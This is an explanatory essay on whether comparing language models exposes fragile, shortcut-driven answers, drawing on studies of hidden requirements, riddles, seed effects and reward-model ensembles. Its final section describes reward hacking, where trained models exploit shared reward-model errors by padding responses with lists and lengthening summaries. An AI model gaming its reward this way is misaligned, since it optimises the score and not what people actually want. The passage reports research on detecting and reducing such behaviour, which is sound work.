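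Suppose a user asks one model about washing the car and checks its answer with a second model. There are four possible cases:

| | First model's answer is robust | First model's answer is fragile |
|---|---|---|
| Second model agrees | Both say "drive", and both would say "walk" for the gift card | Both say "walk" because the distance is short |
| Second model disagrees | The first says "drive" and would switch for the gift card; the second says "walk" | The first says "walk" because the distance is short; the second says "drive" |

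Disagreement between two models doesn't show whose answer is fragile, because it could be either one's. Both answers may be robust if the question is ambiguous, or fragile if the models use different shortcuts. Models can also agree on a correct answer that is fragile. For example, two models that recommend driving for every errand would both answer the original question correctly but get the one about the gift card wrong.

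### When every model takes the same shortcut

The most dangerous case is agreement on a fragile answer, because a user who compares models will take it as reassurance. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, studied it in seven models whose output probabilities they could read directly. They varied the distance d to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and computed:

s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

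A positive score means that the model prefers walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where the choice should depend on distance. If a model recognised that the car has to be at the car wash, its score there should stay negative at every distance and ideally not vary with distance at all. If it merely treated the errand as one more reason to drive, the two curves would have the same shape:

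s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

The second pattern appeared in all seven models. The two curves correlated at 0.80 to 0.97, and the errand lowered the score by an average of 2.0 to 10.1, depending on the model. With the car wash 100 metres away, six models preferred walking in all six wordings of the question. They switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in every wording, but its score also fell with distance. It got the right answer because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. At 10 metres, its score for the coffee shop was 0.9, so a shift of about −2.5 was enough to make it recommend driving. A user who compared it with one of the others would have seen a disagreement and might have wrongly concluded that it reasoned differently. On a broader set of 142 questions with hidden requirements, it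 was the least accurate of 14 models, at 70.6%.

Li and colleagues then wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which changing a word or two removes the hidden requirement. For example, moving a couch requires a vehicle, but if the couch is changed to a lamp, it can be carried by hand. Human raters confirmed that each edit reversed the sensible choice. The researchers measured how often ten models chose the more cautious action when the requirement applied (p_A) and when it didn't (p_R). The difference, S = p_A − p_R, is 1 for a model that always switches and 0 for one whose choices don't depend on the requirement.

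| | Cautious when needed (p_A) | Cautious when not needed (p_R) | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were almost always right when the requirement applied, so they almost always agreed. But in 19 of the 100 scenarios, Claude usually chose the cautious action in both versions. Checking its original answers against DeepSeek's would have exposed almost none of these cases. Li and colleagues call such answers right for the wrong reason only in a behavioural sense, because the test doesn't show how a model computed them.

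Many models can fail in the same direction. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares genuine riddles with questions that sound like riddles but have plain, literal answers. All nine models did worse on the imitations, averaging 50.7% compared with 84.9% on the riddles. Memorisation explains part of the gap, since the models that could reproduce more of the riddles also solved more of them. The models' tendency to look for a clever answer where none was needed is harder to explain by memorisation.

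Some shortcuts are less widely shared. Hu and colleagues also wrote 500 everyday questions in which a tempting option violated a practical requirement. DeepSeek missed 182, Claude 81, GPT 44 and Gemini 18. Gemini was therefore right on at least 164 of the questions DeepSeek missed, so checking where their answers differed would have flagged at least 90% of DeepSeek's errors.

Hu and colleagues theorize that a model makes such errors when the shortcut's association is more common in the training text than the association the question requires. If companies train on similar text, their models could easily learn the same shortcuts. But the theory assumes much of its conclusion, because it takes for granted that the rest of the question doesn't affect the balance between the two associations.

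Models can fail the same puzzles without sharing a shortcut. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 failed 73% of the puzzles that GPT-6.1 failed, compared with 28% of all puzzles, and 17 of the 193 puzzles compared were not solved by any of nine models. Many of those 17 hide information in how they are presented, so they may just be hard. To show a shared shortcut, researchers would need to find that the models' wrong answers followed the same cue.

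### Whether fragile answers attract disagreement

The direct way to settle the question would be to test many answers with edits, then check whether other models disagreed more with the fragile ones. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this with separately trained models on questions with known answers.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva came closest to testing whether disagreement marks a brittle heuristic, although the moral disputes they used had no agreed answers. They made 11 edited versions of each dispute and recorded how often each model's verdict changed. Surface edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as repeating the question did. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%. On average, a pair of models gave the same verdict on 70.8% of the original disputes.

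These figures imply that much of the disagreement was stable. Two models disagreed in 29% of comparisons, and a given surface edit changed at least one of their verdicts in at most 15% (twice 7.5%). So in at least 14 of every 29 disagreements, or nearly half, both models would have kept their verdicts after the edit.

There was also some sign that unstable verdicts and disagreement go together. When an edit changed at least one model's verdict, agreement between the four models rose by an average of 1.8 percentage points. Agreement could not have risen if all four had agreed at the start, so the rise suggests that many of the changes came from a model that had disagreed with the others. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva interpret it the same way.

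But ambiguity could produce this pattern without any brittle heuristic, because a dispute with several defensible verdicts can divide models and make each of them easier to sway. Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other person. In a separate test, reasoning models agreed on 24.6% of the disputes where they rechecked their conclusions most, and on 81.7% of those where they rechecked least.

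Khan and T compared a reordering test with disagreement on 8,398 multiple-choice questions that have right answers, but the disagreement was between two copies of one model, Qwen3-0.6B. One copy stored its weights with 8 bits each and the other with fewer. On held-out questions, disagreement between the copies predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.684, about the same as the 8-bit copy's own uncertainty (0.682). The reordering test, which involved moving every answer option along by one place and asking the 8-bit copy again, predicted errors better for this small model (0.732). The study used both signals to predict errors, so it doesn't show whether disagreement identifies fragile answers that are right.

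### The same answer by different routes

Models can also agree while using different internal processes. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, trained small Transformers on documents that state a fact several times and later replace it. Suppose a document says three times that someone lives in Paris and then once that they live in Rome. A model asked for the current city can pick the latest value or the rarest one, and both rules give Rome. The two rules agreed on every training document.

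The researchers trained 75 models, three with different random seeds for each of 25 versions of the data. All 75 scored at least 99.9% on familiar documents. To tell the rules apart, they then changed all but the first "Paris" to "Rome". Rome is still the latest value, but Paris is now the rarest, so a model that relies on rarity should shift its probability towards Paris.

For one version of the data, this shift occurred on 9.8% of documents with one seed, 47.7% with another and 97.7% with the third. In 13 of the 25 versions, the figure varied by more than 30 percentage points between seeds. It also rose from 34% to 86% within one training run, between steps 10,000 and 12,000, while the model's accuracy stayed at 100%.

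Earlier experiments on forming questions showed that seeds can lead models to give different answers. Liao and Liang measured shifts in probability, so the seed's effect may not have appeared in the answers. Two runs could rely on different cues and still both answer Rome after the edit. The training data reliably affected when the models learned to look up the fact instead of copying whatever was at a certain position. With three repetitions of the old value, this took an average of about 4,000 to 6,000 steps, depending on the seed. With 12 or more, it usually took about 400.

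High accuracy on biased data can also hide a faulty process. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks to continue patterns. After "cat dog dog, sun moon", the right continuation is "moon", and after "cat dog cat, sun moon" it is "sun". In the most biased training data, half of the words appeared only in the first role (cat, sun) and half only in the second (dog, moon). A network could then identify the pattern from the third word alone, without comparing it with the earlier ones.

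Accuracy on familiar sequences stayed near its maximum at every level of bias. The researchers changed the network's internal representation of the pattern and measured how often its answer switched to match. The rate fell from 98% with unbiased data to nearly 0% with fully biased data, so the networks had evidently stopped relying on that representation. When the researchers reversed the words' roles, Transformers trained on fully biased data failed if the data had only 100 different words but succeeded with much larger vocabularies.

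A simpler network without attention, the Transformer's mechanism for relating words, showed the same pattern of success and failure. Li and Webb don't yet know how this network represents the rule. A user who paired it with a Transformer would have two very different designs, but both would tend to fail on the same reversed sequences if they had learned from the same biased data with a small vocabulary.

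Similar answers can also come from processes that differ in robustness. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) looked for the parts of two Pythia models that use "marinated" to work out what "lamb" means in "marinated lamb". In the model with 14 million weights, these parts worked much less well when other words separated the clue from the noun. The model with 410 million weights had several parts that were less affected by the separation.

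Agreement between models is better evidence that an answer is right if the models could have reached different answers. Suppose two models each answer 70% of some unfamiliar yes/no questions correctly. If they use the same shortcut, they always agree, and their shared answer is right 70% of the time. If they use different shortcuts that fail independently, both are right on 49% of questions and both are wrong on 9%, so an answer they agree on is right 84% of the time (0.49 / 0.58). If the two cases are equally likely, the figure is 75%. Agreement on familiar questions doesn't show whether the models share a shortcut, because training has already led different shortcuts to the same answers.

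### Ensembles of reward models

Reward models provide a practical test of whether comparing different training runs reveals their faults. Developers train a language model to produce responses that a reward model scores highly, which also encourages reward hacking, where responses exploit the reward model's mistakes. If several reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores should make reward hacking harder.

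Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each version five times on human preferences, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. On familiar data, the standard deviation of the 25 models' accuracies was at most 1.2 percentage points for any task and size. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 new responses, they picked different ones more than half the time.

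For a summarisation task, the researchers generated many summaries and kept the one with the highest reward. They then used a larger reward model to compare it with a summary from the original language model.

| Reward used to choose the summary | Preferred to the original model's summary |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Average of five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Average of five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

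The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. For summaries, a separate language model, PaLM 2, also preferred the ensembles with different pretraining seeds. For helpfulness, it preferred both kinds of ensemble to single reward models, with no significant difference between the two kinds.

Even the more varied ensembles shared faults. After reinforcement learning with such an ensemble, the share of an assistant's responses that contained lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. All the members rewarded these changes, so averaging their scores did not prevent them.

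The preference data can partly explain the longer summaries, because people chose slightly longer ones on average. The data can't explain the lists in the same way, because lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction once the responses no longer resembled their training data. If so, disagreement between the models would be least useful for the responses whose rewards were least reliable.

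*UMM-RM* (2025) describes later attempts to get the benefits of an ensemble with less compute, such as giving one model several output layers, fine-tuning small sets of added weights or averaging the weights of several models. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the later work they knew of on added weights and weight averaging varied only the fine-tuning. These methods avoid repeated pretraining, but they lose the differences between separately pretrained models, which helped most in the 2023 experiments.
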